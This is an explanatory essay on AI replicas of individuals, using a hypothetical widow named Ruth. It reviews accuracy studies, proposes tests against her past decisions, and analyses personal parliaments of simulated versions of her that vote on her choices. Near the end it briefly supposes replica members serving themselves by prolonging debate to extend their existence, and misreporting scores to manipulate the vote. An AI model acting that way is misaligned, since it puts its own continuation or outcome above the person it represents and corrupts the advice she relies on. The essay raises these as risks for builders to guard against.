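An interview lets the person choose what to talk about. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. Its script, which sociologists wrote for the American Voices Project, started with the person's life story and went on to current social issues. The interviewer also asked its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. No standard questionnaire would have asked Ruth about Portugal, but she might well have mentioned it when asked for her life story.

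Even a long interview leaves most things unsaid. Park and his co-authors have since rewritten their paper as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, with new simulations by a 2026 model. They found that the transcripts contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the survey questions they wanted to predict, and some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model had little to go on except its general knowledge of people.

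Questionnaires cover more topics than interviews in the same time. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 US adults over 500 questions in four sessions, totalling about two and a half hours per person. The questions covered personality, reasoning, financial knowledge, attitudes to risk and reactions to well-known psychology experiments. Everyone answers the same questions, so a researcher can see where one person differs from the rest. But a questionnaire only records what its writer thought to ask. Park and colleagues found that replicas built from interviews did better on questions about work, religion and well-being, while replicas built from questionnaires did better on attitudes.

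Old messages show what people wrote when nobody was studying them. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a replica of the paper's lead author from 434,085 messages he had sent or received on six platforms between 2013 and 2024. He had written 38.9% of them. The archive involved 2,949 other people, who had not agreed to take part. It was also incomplete, because dating apps export only the user's half of a conversation and he had removed sensitive exchanges by hand. Ruth's email has a larger gap. People rarely write to the person they live with, so her ten years of messages will contain a lot about her daughter and hardly anything about her marriage.

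A builder can also reuse data collected for another purpose. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes replicas built from existing household surveys, which cover topics such as employment, family and use of time. It calls every replica a "lossy representation" because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

All of these sources consist mainly of what people say. Receipts, bookings and bank statements show what people did, and these records matter if the builder wants to know their revealed preferences. Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behaviour because interviews and questionnaires did not help their replicas predict how people would act when money was at stake.

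### From evidence to answers

The simplest way to use an interview, and the one Park and colleagues chose, is to put the whole transcript into the model's input and instruct it to answer as that person. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary that kept the facts but dropped the person's wording, accuracy on a survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. When they instead deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell to 67.1%. A model with only demographic information scored 60.4%, so a fifth of the interview gave about three-quarters of the improvement.

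The format seems to matter even less. Toubia and colleagues tried a dozen ways of using their questionnaire data, including summaries, structured files, step-by-step reasoning instructions and further training, and accuracy stayed between 68% and 72%.

Ten years of messages may be too long to include in full, so the software has to select from them. Wellyanto's team cut the archive into short passages and, at each turn of a conversation, retrieved the 50 that most resembled what the speakers had just said. They added a personality test, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography.

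*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on public figures. It drew 671,424 question-and-answer pairs from 23,536 transcripts of interviews with 1,000 people. The oldest 80% of each person's interviews served as evidence and the newest 20% as the test. The main comparison covered 100 people and 30,355 test questions. Three language models judged how well each generated answer matched the real one and whether it contradicted known facts about the person.

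Giving the model the person's 100 most relevant earlier answers produced a good match in content and personality, but giving it 1,000 earlier answers in date order produced fewer contradictions. One judge found contradictions in 19.9% of answers when the model received only the person's name, 14.9% with retrieval and 12.4% with the 1,000 answers. Another judge's figures were 7.1%, 6.3% and 5.7%, so the ordering is more reliable than the size of the effect. Content scores also improved only slightly, by between a quarter and two-fifths of a point on a five-point scale. When human annotators compared pairs of answers that the AI judge had scored one point apart, they agreed with the judge only 45.6% of the time.

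The improvement may be modest because the model already had a lot of information about famous people. Ruth isn't famous, so evidence should help her replica more, but she has given one interview rather than dozens. When Li and colleagues extended three of the methods to all 1,000 people, most of whom had left much less material, contradictions rose by 27% to 40%.

Further training gave mixed results. Li and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of the 100 people. The trained models scored higher on personality match than the same model given 100 earlier answers in its input (77.8% versus 74.8%), but they also produced more contradictions (16.6% versus 13.8%). Li and colleagues conclude that training captures how someone communicates but not what they know. This is slightly overstated, because the trained models also did best on multiple-choice questions about the person's own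 facts. Still, a builder who cares more about getting Ruth's plans right than about imitating her humor should probably start with retrieval.

### When the evidence is thin

In most of these experiments, the model had to answer every question. Claude Opus 5.5, which Park and colleagues used in their newer simulations, answered every item for all 1,052 participants, so the published accuracy includes many questions on which it had almost no evidence. A researcher needs a full set of answers, but when the model has so little evidence, Ruth's daughter would be better off hearing "she never said".

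A builder could require the replica to decline a question unless it can find a passage that states or implies the answer. This rule is easy to explain and audit, but going by Park and colleagues' count, an interview-based replica that followed it would decline to answer about half of their survey.

The other approach is to have the replica give a probability for each possible answer and to stay silent below some threshold. The threshold should depend on what a mistake costs. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c* and silence is worth nothing, then answering at probability *p* is worthwhile only when

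*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the replica should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the replica should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

Suppose a replica matches Ruth on 68 questions out of 100, and 48 of these matches are among the 60 questions on which it states high confidence. If it answers only those 60, it makes 12 mistakes instead of 32. This works only if the replica's stated confidence tracks its accuracy, and a language model can give a high probability to a guess. The builder therefore has to check the probabilities against Ruth's real answers. The Brier score, which Park and colleagues used on 200 participants, averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes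 are penalized heavily. A replica that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 on that question if Ruth says yes and 0.81 if she says no.

### Normalised accuracy

People do not always agree with themselves. Someone who says in March that the courts are too lenient may say in April that they are about right, because they changed their mind, misread the question or had no settled view. It seems unfair to expect a replica to match answers that the person would not repeat. Park and colleagues therefore had every participant answer the questions again two weeks later, and calculated:

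normalised accuracy = (share of answers on which the replica matches the person) ÷ (share on which the person matches their own earlier answers)

If a person repeats 80% of their answers after two weeks and the replica matches 68%, the score is 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85. The replica is still wrong on 32 questions in 100, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean it is right 85% of the time.

The score also means little without a simpler guess to compare it with. Suppose that a model which knows only the person's age, sex, race and politics matches 60 answers in 100. Its normalised accuracy is already 0.75. The interview has then added eight correct answers in 100, which is 40% of the gap between the demographic guess and the person's own consistency. That share is a more accurate summary of what the builder achieved than 0.85.

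Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1.0. Suppose Ruth answers a yes-or-no question afresh each time and says yes on 70% of occasions. She will agree with herself with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A replica that always says yes will match her with probability 0.7, for a normalised accuracy of 0.7 / 0.58, or about 1.2. It matches her answers more often than she does because it leaves out her doubts. Brunet (2026) argues in *Identity from the Outside* that over a long period a replica should instead match how likely the person is to give each possible response. On this view, a good replica would report that Ruth usually says yes and sometimes says no.

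The ratio also doesn't show which questions the replica got wrong. Two replicas could both score 0.85 even if one matches Ruth's firm convictions but misses her passing moods, and the other does the opposite. Her family would much rather have the first.

### What the interviews added

In the original study, Park and colleagues tested their replicas on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The replicas matched 68.85% of participants' answers, while participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the widely quoted score of 0.85. Replicas given only demographic information scored 0.71, and those given a short paragraph the participant had written scored 0.70.

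For the rewritten paper, the researchers checked every survey question against every interview question and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped. The table shows the results for the remaining 150. The last column divides each figure by the participants' own consistency.

| What the model had | Answers matched (%) | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person (the sample's most common answer each time) | 59.3 | 0.75 |
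| A paragraph by the participant | 59.7 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4 | 0.76 |
| Survey answers | 69.3 | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 0.92 |
| Interview and survey answers, in a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2 | 0.95 |
| The participant's own answers, two weeks later | 79.5 | 1.00 |

A replica built from someone's demographics scores only about one point higher than a rule that predicts the most popular answer for everyone. Using the interview closes about half of the remaining gap between that score and the person's own consistency, and using the interview and survey together closes about two-thirds. This is a substantial improvement, but the best score came from a model trained on hundreds of other people's answers to the same questions it had to predict. Few builders will have such data, and none exists for a decision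 like a widow's choice between moving to her daughter's town and moving to Porto.

The rewritten paper also changes a conclusion. In 2024 the researchers found that replicas built from interviews clearly outperformed those built from surveys, by 0.85 to 0.76 in a test on 100 participants, and they called interviews more effective and efficient. In the new simulations the two perform equally well. This may be partly because the older survey-based replicas were given no answers from the same category as the question being tested, while the newer ones lacked only the answers to the tested questions. A replica can more easily predict what someone thinks of prisons if it has their answers about the courts and the police.

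Progress in language models seems to have mattered less than the evidence about the person. The interview-based figure was 68.85% with a 2024 model and 69.4% with a 2026 model, but the comparison is rough because the question sets differ.

Three of the researchers founded Simile, the company that sells research with replicas, and a fourth owns shares in it. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, and they have made their code and overall results public.

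### The mega-study

Toubia and colleagues reported a similar headline figure. They held back 88 questions, mostly from psychology experiments and a pricing exercise, built replicas from the other answers and had participants answer the 88 again two weeks later. Their measure gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a replica that says 6 when the person said 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The replicas averaged 71.7% and the participants' repeat answers averaged 81.7%, for a ratio of 0.88. But random answers scored 59.2%, so the replicas covered only a little over half of the distance from random guessing to the person's own consistency. The researchers did not compare the replicas with guesses based on demographics.

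Many of the same researchers then ran a harder test. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury shopping to hiring by algorithm, and 1,784 took part. The team preregistered 164 outcomes and gave each replica all of its person's earlier answers, which covered hundreds of questions about character, finances and reasoning. Those answers added almost nothing to accuracy. On the same kind of measure, the replicas scored 0.748, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.746 scored by a model given only 14 demographic facts. With no personal information the model scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

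The full data did help to rank people. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the replicas' answers and people's own, which is 1 when the replicas put everyone in the right order with the right relative spacing and 0 when their answers don't track the differences between people. It averaged 0.20 with the full data, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. The researchers give an example of how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A demographic model answers 3 for both, and a full replica answers 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the full replica correctly rates the second person as feeling less in control than the first.

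A ranking may be enough for a company deciding which customers to approach first. It is of little help to Ruth's family, because they need to know what she wants, not whether she wants it more than her neighbour does.

### Why the results differ

Most of the gap probably comes from how closely the test questions matched the evidence about each person. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, which a life-story interview covers at least indirectly and on which people hold fairly steady views. Peng and colleagues asked people to react to unfamiliar articles, adverts and job offers. Park and colleagues also warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting someone's exercise habits.

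Tests also overstate a replica's accuracy when the model's training data describes them. Replicas in the mega-study strongly tended to keep the default option in a classic published experiment, but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed. The model may have learned the classic result from its training data.

The scores are not comparable either. An exact match on a question with several possible answers is hard to get by luck, but random answers score 0.629 under partial credit, which leaves less room to show an advantage. The correlations in the two projects also measure different things. Peng and colleagues point out that the original Park study calculated a correlation across questions for each person. This correlation can be high even when a model has no information about the individual, because nearly everyone cares more about their family than their toothpaste brand.

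A stronger model may explain a little more. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models did no better overall, and the best correlation under any setting was 0.23. However, Park and colleagues repeated one of the mega-study's most damaging tests on their own data and got the opposite result. Their replicas built from demographics matched the person on 61% of answers, and matched a model given no personal information on 75%. Replicas built from the interview and survey answers matched the person on 73% and the impersonal model on 64%. Rich evidence can therefore produce a replica that reflects the particular person, at least on subjects close to the evidence.

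### Whether friends can tell

Wellyanto and colleagues asked friends to judge the likeness instead of using questionnaires. In their Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two anonymous players. One is a person the judge knows, and the other is pretending to be that person. The players discuss an assigned problem, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so that the judge can't identify the real person by asking about shared memories.

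The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three acquaintances. Judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, so people are not very good at telling an acquaintance from an imitator. Then 20 friends of the lead author played without knowing that one of the players was his replica. Judges chose the replica in 7 of 10 rounds when it competed with a human friend imitating him, and in 7 of 20 when it competed with the author himself. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. The study also involved only one target, an older model, and an author typing in two chats at once, so it mainly shows that the method works.

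The friends' comments are more informative than the score. Several noticed too many emojis or the same greeting three times in a row. One called the replica incompetent and got no reaction, whereas his real friend "would've pushed back". The model's prompt included an instruction to stay on topic, which may partly explain why it didn't.

Winning this game would be weak evidence that a replica knows what someone wants. In the all-human rounds, players relied mostly on word choice, typing habits and signs of being organised or outgoing, and rarely on values or preferences. Ruth's replica could convince her oldest friend and still be wrong about the house. Brunet distinguishes resembling a particular person from passing as human, and notes that most of the evidence concerns either passing as human in short conversations or a person's answers to questionnaires.

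The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs large public consultations about AI, describes a more demanding test in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*. An agent would pass this "Volitional Turing Test" if someone could not distinguish its choices from decisions they would have made themselves. But the framework itself tests predictions about groups. A model receives a demographic profile, such as young urban women in the United States, along with that group's answers to earlier questions. It then predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a new question, and CIP compares the prediction with real survey data. The project is still a pilot, and the description gives no scores. Even a perfect score would not show which of the young women held which opinion.

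The Volitional Turing Test also has a problem if the person is the judge. Ruth might accept a plausible answer from her replica as her own, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments accepted a swapped photograph. She should give her answers before she sees any of the replica's.

### Where replicas go wrong

The most common error is drift towards the answers the underlying model would give without any personal information. In the mega-study, the replicas' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to that model's answers than to those of the people they represented. Toubia and colleagues asked participants about a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death and prevents a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the people refused it, but only 4% of the replicas did. About 45% of the people supported more deportations, while 74% of the replicas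 opposed them. Peng and colleagues found that replicas trusted other people more than the people they represented did, and were more comfortable with hiring by algorithm. If the model generally advises the bereaved to avoid big decisions for a year, Ruth's replica may report that she wants to wait.

Replicas also exaggerate the traits they are given. People's opinions fit their politics only loosely. In Park and colleagues' sample, the average strength of the correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology was 0.26. Among demographic replicas it was 0.57, and the interview and survey answers lowered it only to 0.38. A replica of a conservative who worries about climate change is therefore likely to express less worry than she does. The overused emojis in the Personal Imitation Game look like the same error applied to writing style. Ruth's builder should check whether the replica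 exaggerates her thrift. If her email shows that she is careful with money, the replica may turn down every expense on her behalf, including the one she has been saving for.

Replicas are weakest at predicting behaviour. Park and colleagues had participants play five games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, replicas given only demographic information missed people's choices by an average of 0.27. Replicas given a two-hour interview about the person's life and their survey answers missed by 0.29, so the extra information did not help, perhaps because people are more consistent in describing their generosity than in acting on it. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

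The replicas differ from people partly because the models reason too well. In one of Toubia and colleagues' tasks, the replicas always picked the best betting strategy, and only about 30% of people did. In another, 98.8% of the replicas gave the exact number of African countries in the United Nations. In the Allais gambles, every replica took the safer option, while people split and changed their choices between the two versions.

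Toubia and colleagues wonder whether such replicas should count as "improved" humans. The improvement should not be treated as an idealised preference. Railton's Lonnie-Plus starts from Lonnie's needs and corrects his beliefs. A replica that always takes the safer gamble reflects the model's tendencies, and it would make the same choice for a person who loved risk and understood the odds perfectly.

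Accuracy also varies between groups. In the mega-study, it was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In Park and colleagues' study, rich evidence narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. An average over a thousand people is therefore a poor guide to how well a replica represents any one of them, so a builder has to test each replica on the person it represents.

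### A test for Ruth's replica

Ruth's mailbox contains decisions whose outcomes the builder already knows. She accepted some invitations and declined others, repaired the car instead of replacing it, and lent money to a nephew. The builder could test the replica against these decisions.

1. Pick about 60 decisions from the past two years in which her options are clear. Someone outside the project should choose them, and describe each one using only what Ruth knew at the time.
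2. Rebuild the replica before each decision from older records only, so that no later message gives away what she did.
3. Have the replica assign a probability to every option or decline to answer. Repeat this with the options in a different order and in different words, to see whether the prediction holds.
4. Give the same decisions to the same model with no records, to the model with only her age, sex, income and family situation, and to a simple rule that Ruth will do whatever she did last time.
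5. Report how often each was right, how often the replica declined, and how well its probabilities matched the outcomes.

The builder cannot normalise the result, because Ruth can't decide afresh whether to lend her nephew the money. Asking her a separate set of survey questions twice would give some idea of how steady her opinions are.

Sixty decisions also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the replica gets 42 right, or 70%, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 80%. If it beats the demographic model on twelve decisions and loses to it on six, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in four even if the two were equally accurate. A company that advertises an accuracy figure for one customer after a test of this size is overstating its certainty.

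The most useful test cases are Ruth's decisions that the model with no records failed to predict, because any model will correctly predict her when she did what most people do. If the replica correctly predicts the decisions that the other model missed, it has learned something about her. If its predictions mostly match the other model's, the interview and the email have added little.

The builder should also score separately the decisions Ruth made after her husband's death. Before the spring, she made many of her choices jointly with him, so a replica that predicts them well may be capturing the couple's preferences rather than hers. Only a few of the sixty decisions will come from the months since then, and nearly all of the sixty will be small. Ruth has perhaps moved house twice in her adult life, so success in predicting how she handles invitations and car repairs is weak evidence that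 the replica can predict her decision about Portugal.

The builder can check the replica's predictions of Ruth's revealed preferences against her real decisions, and its predictions of her stated preferences against her answers to questions asked in advance. Ruth could also mark which of the 60 decisions she stands by, and the builder could test whether the replica predicts what she endorses, but only on matters she has already thought over. Christman's standard requires that she would approve of the way her dislike of travel arose, and no record can settle whether she would. There is also no correct answer to test the replica against when Ruth hasn't made up her mind, or when the builder has turned her conflicting wishes into a consistent ranking that she doesn't have.

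The test cannot measure idealised preferences either, because no fully informed Ruth exists to give the right answers. It would even penalise a replica for predicting what a fully informed Ruth would choose. Suppose Ruth renewed her husband's breakdown cover in July because she never opened the letter. The test would mark a replica wrong for predicting that she would cancel, even if she would have cancelled had she read the letter.

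## Settling one person's conflicting preferences in a parliament of replicas

A builder could try to simulate a fully informed Ruth and ask her what the real Ruth should do. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single informed version of a person can do this. One response is a personal parliament, in which several replicas or extrapolated versions of one person bargain and vote on what the person wants. An extrapolated version is a simulation of the person as they would become after specified changes or experiences, such as a Ruth who has spent a year in Porto. A replica in the parliament is called a member.

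### Sobel's objections to a single advisor

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues against the idea that a person's good is whatever they would prefer if they were fully informed. His first objection is that there would be too many voices, because a person's outlook would change over the years even with full information. Ruth at 40, with a husband and a child at home, would weigh the same facts differently from Ruth at 61. If the two informed versions of Ruth disagree, the builder can pick one, but any choice of date looks arbitrary. The builder can combine their advice, but then needs a rule for trading one version's wishes against the other's. Or the builder can claim that full information would make them agree, but would need to show this.

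Two more objections concern how an advisor could learn enough. Sobel holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Ruth can read about being a widow in a foreign city, but she can't learn from reading what it is like to live there alone. Once she has done so for a year, she can no longer find out what it is like never to have left home. An advisor would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and regain all the memories at the end.

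Sobel doubts that this treatment would produce a good judge. An advisor who remembers fifty lives at once has an outlook that none of those lives included. A life that seemed contented to the person living it may look narrow to someone who remembers the other forty-nine. The treatment might also drive the advisor insane. A defender can stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody who resembled Ruth closely enough to advise her would.

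Finally, the advisor might decide that the real Ruth would be better off dead. Having known and experienced so much more than Ruth, the advisor may see Ruth's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage. Sobel accepts that death is sometimes in a person's interest, but he worries that the advisor would reach this verdict by comparing Ruth's life with the advisor's own extraordinary one, when Ruth's life may be good by any ordinary standard.

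These objections rest on Sobel's claim, quoted in Murphy (1999), that the limitations full information removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, Ruth's asparagus bed matters to her partly because she has one garden and perhaps twenty-five more summers.

### Seating several versions

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) asked whether Sobel's objections also defeat extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's version of the ideal advisor, when a system applies it to one person. They point out that an ideal advisor theory defines a person's good, so a single implausible answer can refute it, whereas extrapolated volition is a method for finding out what someone wants, which can make some mistakes and still be worth using.

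They then propose a system that simulates many versions of the person, starting from different times in the person's life and following different paths from each. The system seats some of these versions in a parliament, where they vote on the available choices and trade votes. Ruth's builder might start from her records up to 2016, up to 2021 and up to this autumn, and from each point simulate a Ruth who stays, one who moves near her daughter and one who goes abroad.

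The parliament deals with the problem of too many voices by giving each voice a vote. It also avoids both problems with amnesia, because each member lives only one life and has nothing to forget. But Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that no member can then compare her own life with all the others. Seven diners who have each eaten a different dish can vote on which is best, but each knows the other six dishes only from the menu. Their proposal leaves open whether the members' combined knowledge is good enough.

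The "better off dead" objection still applies to a parliament because its members may share the same bias. If they have all advanced far beyond the real Ruth, they may all look down on her life, and adding more members like them would not change the verdict. Yudkowsky replied that people judge gains and losses relative to their current situation, and feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. A system would have to remove this inconsistency anyway to get coherent advice from a person. The corrected advisor would then judge Ruth's possible lives by how Ruth would experience them, and would count a pleasant summer as a gain. This would work if Ruth had consistent values underneath the inconsistency, but the experiments on preference reversals give reason to doubt that she does. It seems safer to seat only versions of Ruth who are a few ordinary years away from her, since an experience like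 a year in Porto is unlikely to convince them that life in her old house is worse than death.

With current technology, the members would also lack the experience that Sobel thinks they need. A builder can add a description of a year in Porto to Ruth's records and have a language model answer as if she had lived it, but the answer is a guess about how the year would change her. A member's "vote" is a ballot or a set of scores produced by a language model. Far more detailed simulations might come closer to real experience, but they would raise the question of whether the members had moral claims of their own.

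### The parliament for moral uncertainty

Muehlhauser and Williamson borrowed the parliament from Nick Bostrom, who suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord, a fellow philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom and Ord wanted to know how someone should act when they are unsure which moral theory is correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the fullest account of their answer.

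Their example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She gives 40% probability to a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30% to one that also counts the welfare of animals such as pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule that forbids pork. If she follows her most probable theory, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance. Neither method takes into account how much is at stake. If only human welfare counts, her choice makes dinner slightly better or worse, but on each of the other theories at least one of the dishes is seriously wrong.

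She could instead score each dish under each theory, weight the scores by her confidence in the theories, and pick the dish with the highest average. This probably favours the curry. But a theory that treats killing an insect as just as bad as killing a person could determine most of her decisions, even if she thought it almost certainly false. There is also no agreed way to put the scores of different theories on one scale.

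In the moral parliament, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, so Kira's four theories have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. The delegates bargain and then vote. A theory gets no extra delegates if it implies that every question is vital, but its delegates can give way on minor questions in return for support on the ones they care about. Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

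Newberry and Ord recommend proportional-chances voting. Each delegate casts one vote, and a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Under ordinary majority voting, a bloc with 51 seats could ignore the other 49. Under the lottery, even a small bloc has some chance of winning, so the large bloc has a reason to offer it something. But a lottery will sometimes pick an option almost everyone dislikes. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, then choose the option with the most votes. Since the delegates are imaginary, Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they don't know this. Someone who builds the delegates from language models may find it harder to hide, since the models' training data may include descriptions of the trick.

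Bargaining can find compromises that averaging misses. Suppose a theory with 70% of the seats scores two options at 10 and 1, and a theory with 30% scores them at 1 and 10. A third option scores 7.5 on the larger theory and 5 on the smaller. The weighted average is 7.3 for the larger theory's favourite and 6.75 for the compromise, so averaging selects the favourite. In the lottery, the larger theory's delegates can expect 7.3 and the smaller theory's 3.7, so both blocs do better by agreeing on the third option.

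Newberry and Ord suggest that a parliament could also choose compromises that score too low for averaging to pick, whatever the weights. Their voting rule, which picks the winner by lottery, makes this less likely than they imply. If two theories have equal seats, and each side's delegates score their favorite option at 10 and the other side's at 1, the lottery has an expected score of 5.5 for both sides. Neither side should then accept a compromise it scores at 5, unless its delegates dislike gambling.

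### Whom to seat and what to ask

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, which invited readers to work out the mathematics together, describes the basic model as under-specified. A parliament for one person leaves even more open, because the seats no longer have an obvious meaning. In Kira's parliament, each theory gets delegates according to how likely she thinks it is to be true. That rule can't assign seats to the Ruth of 2016, because she is not a theory.

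How many seats the Ruth of 2016 should get depends on what the members of the parliament represent. If they are rival guesses about what Ruth wants today, the builder should give the most seats to the most likely guesses, and the Ruth of 2016 should have few or none. If they represent periods of Ruth's life that each deserve a say, the Ruth of 2016 might have as many seats as the Ruth of this autumn. The first interpretation better fits the purpose of a replica, which is to work out what a living person wants. A builder who chooses the second assumes that Ruth's past selves have a claim on her future, and Ruth may not agree.

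Even then, the builder has to decide which paths to simulate. Newberry and Ord's delegates vote as individuals, so it doesn't matter whether ninety delegates belong to one kind of utilitarianism or are split evenly among ten similar kinds. Newberry and Ord count this as an advantage, but it depends on having probabilities to divide among the similar options. If Ruth's builder simply gives each simulated path a seat, and simulates four slightly different years in Portugal and one way of staying at home, Portugal starts with four seats to one.

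Adding seats makes the result depend less on which members happen to be drawn. Suppose 55% of the plausible versions of Ruth would prefer a year abroad to staying. A parliament of seven, drawn at random, will have a majority for staying about 39% of the time. With 101 members, this falls to about 16%. But more seats don't help with errors that all members share, such as a drift towards the underlying model's own answers.

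Someone also has to set the agenda, which means choosing the options and how many decisions to consider together. Ruth's three options leave out renting near her daughter for one winter, which might suit her better than any of them. If the parliament considers one decision at a time, members can't give way on a small matter now in return for a bigger one later, and they may end up with a series of decisions that is worse by every member's standards than another they could have chosen. Putting all of Ruth's future decisions into one vote would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense, which for Ruth probably means deciding about the house, the move and the travel together, and leaving out her choice of car.

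The order of votes can also change the result. In a parliament of three, one member might rank the options from best to worst as staying, moving, and going abroad. Another might rank them as moving, going abroad, and staying, and the last as going abroad, staying, and moving. Two of the three then prefer staying to moving, two prefer moving to going abroad, and two prefer going abroad to staying. If the parliament votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining option, that option always wins, so whoever sets the order decides which option the parliament reports as Ruth's preference.

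### Seven versions of Ruth

Suppose the builder seats seven members. Three come from paths where Ruth stayed in her house, two from paths where she moved, and two from paths where she went abroad. Each member scores the three options from 0 to 10 for the real Ruth.

| Members | Stay | Move near daughter | Year abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stayers | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Two movers | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Two travellers | 2 | 5 | 6 |

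The stayers are close to indifferent, but the movers feel strongly. Under plurality voting, which ignores everything except first choices, each member votes for her favourite, and staying wins with three votes to two for each of the other two options.

If the parliament compares the options in pairs, the year abroad wins because a majority prefers it to each of the others. The movers and travellers prefer it to staying, by four votes to three, and the stayers and travellers prefer it to moving, by five to two. It wins even though few members rank it first.

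Moving wins on total score, with 42 points against 31 for the year abroad and 22 for staying. The movers' two scores of 10 make up nearly half of the winning total. That much influence is justified if they are that much more enthusiastic, but not if they just tend to give extreme scores, as some people give every film either ten stars or none.

Newberry and Ord mention limiting this effect by setting each member's score for her worst option to 0 and for her best to 1. A stayer's scores of 6, 4 and 5 become 1, 0 and 0.5. A mover's become 0, 1 and 0.2, and a traveller's become 0, 0.75 and 1. The totals are now 3 for staying, 3.5 for moving and 3.9 for the year abroad, so the year abroad wins again.

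The result also depends on which replicas the builder seats. With two stayers instead of three, two of the four rules would have given a different answer.

| Rule | Winner with seven members | Winner with one stayer fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Stay (3 votes to 2 and 2) | Three-way tie |
| Comparison in pairs | Year abroad | Year abroad |
| Summed scores | Move (42 points) | Move (38 points) |
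| Scores rescaled from 0 to 1 | Year abroad (3.9 to 3.5) | Move (3.5 to 3.4) |

Members who know the rule can also manipulate it. If the three stayers reported scores of 10, 0 and 5 instead of 6, 4 and 5, staying would win on summed scores with 34 points, against 30 for moving and 31 for the year abroad. The builder can reduce this risk by collecting the scores before telling the members anything about how the software will count them.

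Under proportional-chances voting, staying would have a three in seven chance, and moving and the year abroad two in seven each. By their own scores, the lottery is worth about 5.1 to stayers, 3.4 to movers and 4 to travellers. None of the three options beats the lottery for everyone. The year abroad falls just short of the lottery for the stayers, who score it 5, but the movers would hate it.

The members therefore have a reason to look for a new option. One of them might propose that Ruth let the house, spend six months in Portugal and then rent for six months near her daughter. If the stayers and travellers score this at 5.5 and the movers at 6, all seven should prefer it to the lottery. But the deal has to be binding, because the stayers could expect 5.7 instead of 5.5 if they voted for staying after all while the other four members kept to it.

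A plan that Ruth hadn't thought of is probably the most useful thing a personal parliament could produce. She has no good reason to accept the winner under any of the voting rules, since another reasonable rule produces a different one. But she can decide whether she likes a new plan without trusting the vote.

### Whether the members would serve Ruth

Critics of the proposal worry that members might serve themselves by prolonging the debate to extend their own existence, or by recommending whatever would make the person most like them. Language models that play a role for a few minutes probably have no existence to extend, but the tendency to favour their own path is a practical danger. A model told to answer as the Ruth who loved Porto will probably recommend Porto, because that is how such a character would talk. In the example, every member's favourite is the path she came from, so the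 plurality vote of three, two and two only repeats the number of seats the builder gave to each path.

It helps a little to use Railton's wording and have each member say what she would want for the real Ruth, who hasn't lived in Porto and may not enjoy it. The builder can also check how often members vote against their own path. If a Ruth who spent the year abroad recommends staying at home, her vote is stronger evidence than a vote for Portugal would be, provided her reasons come from Ruth's records. If no member ever votes against her own path, the builder should ignore the count of first choices.

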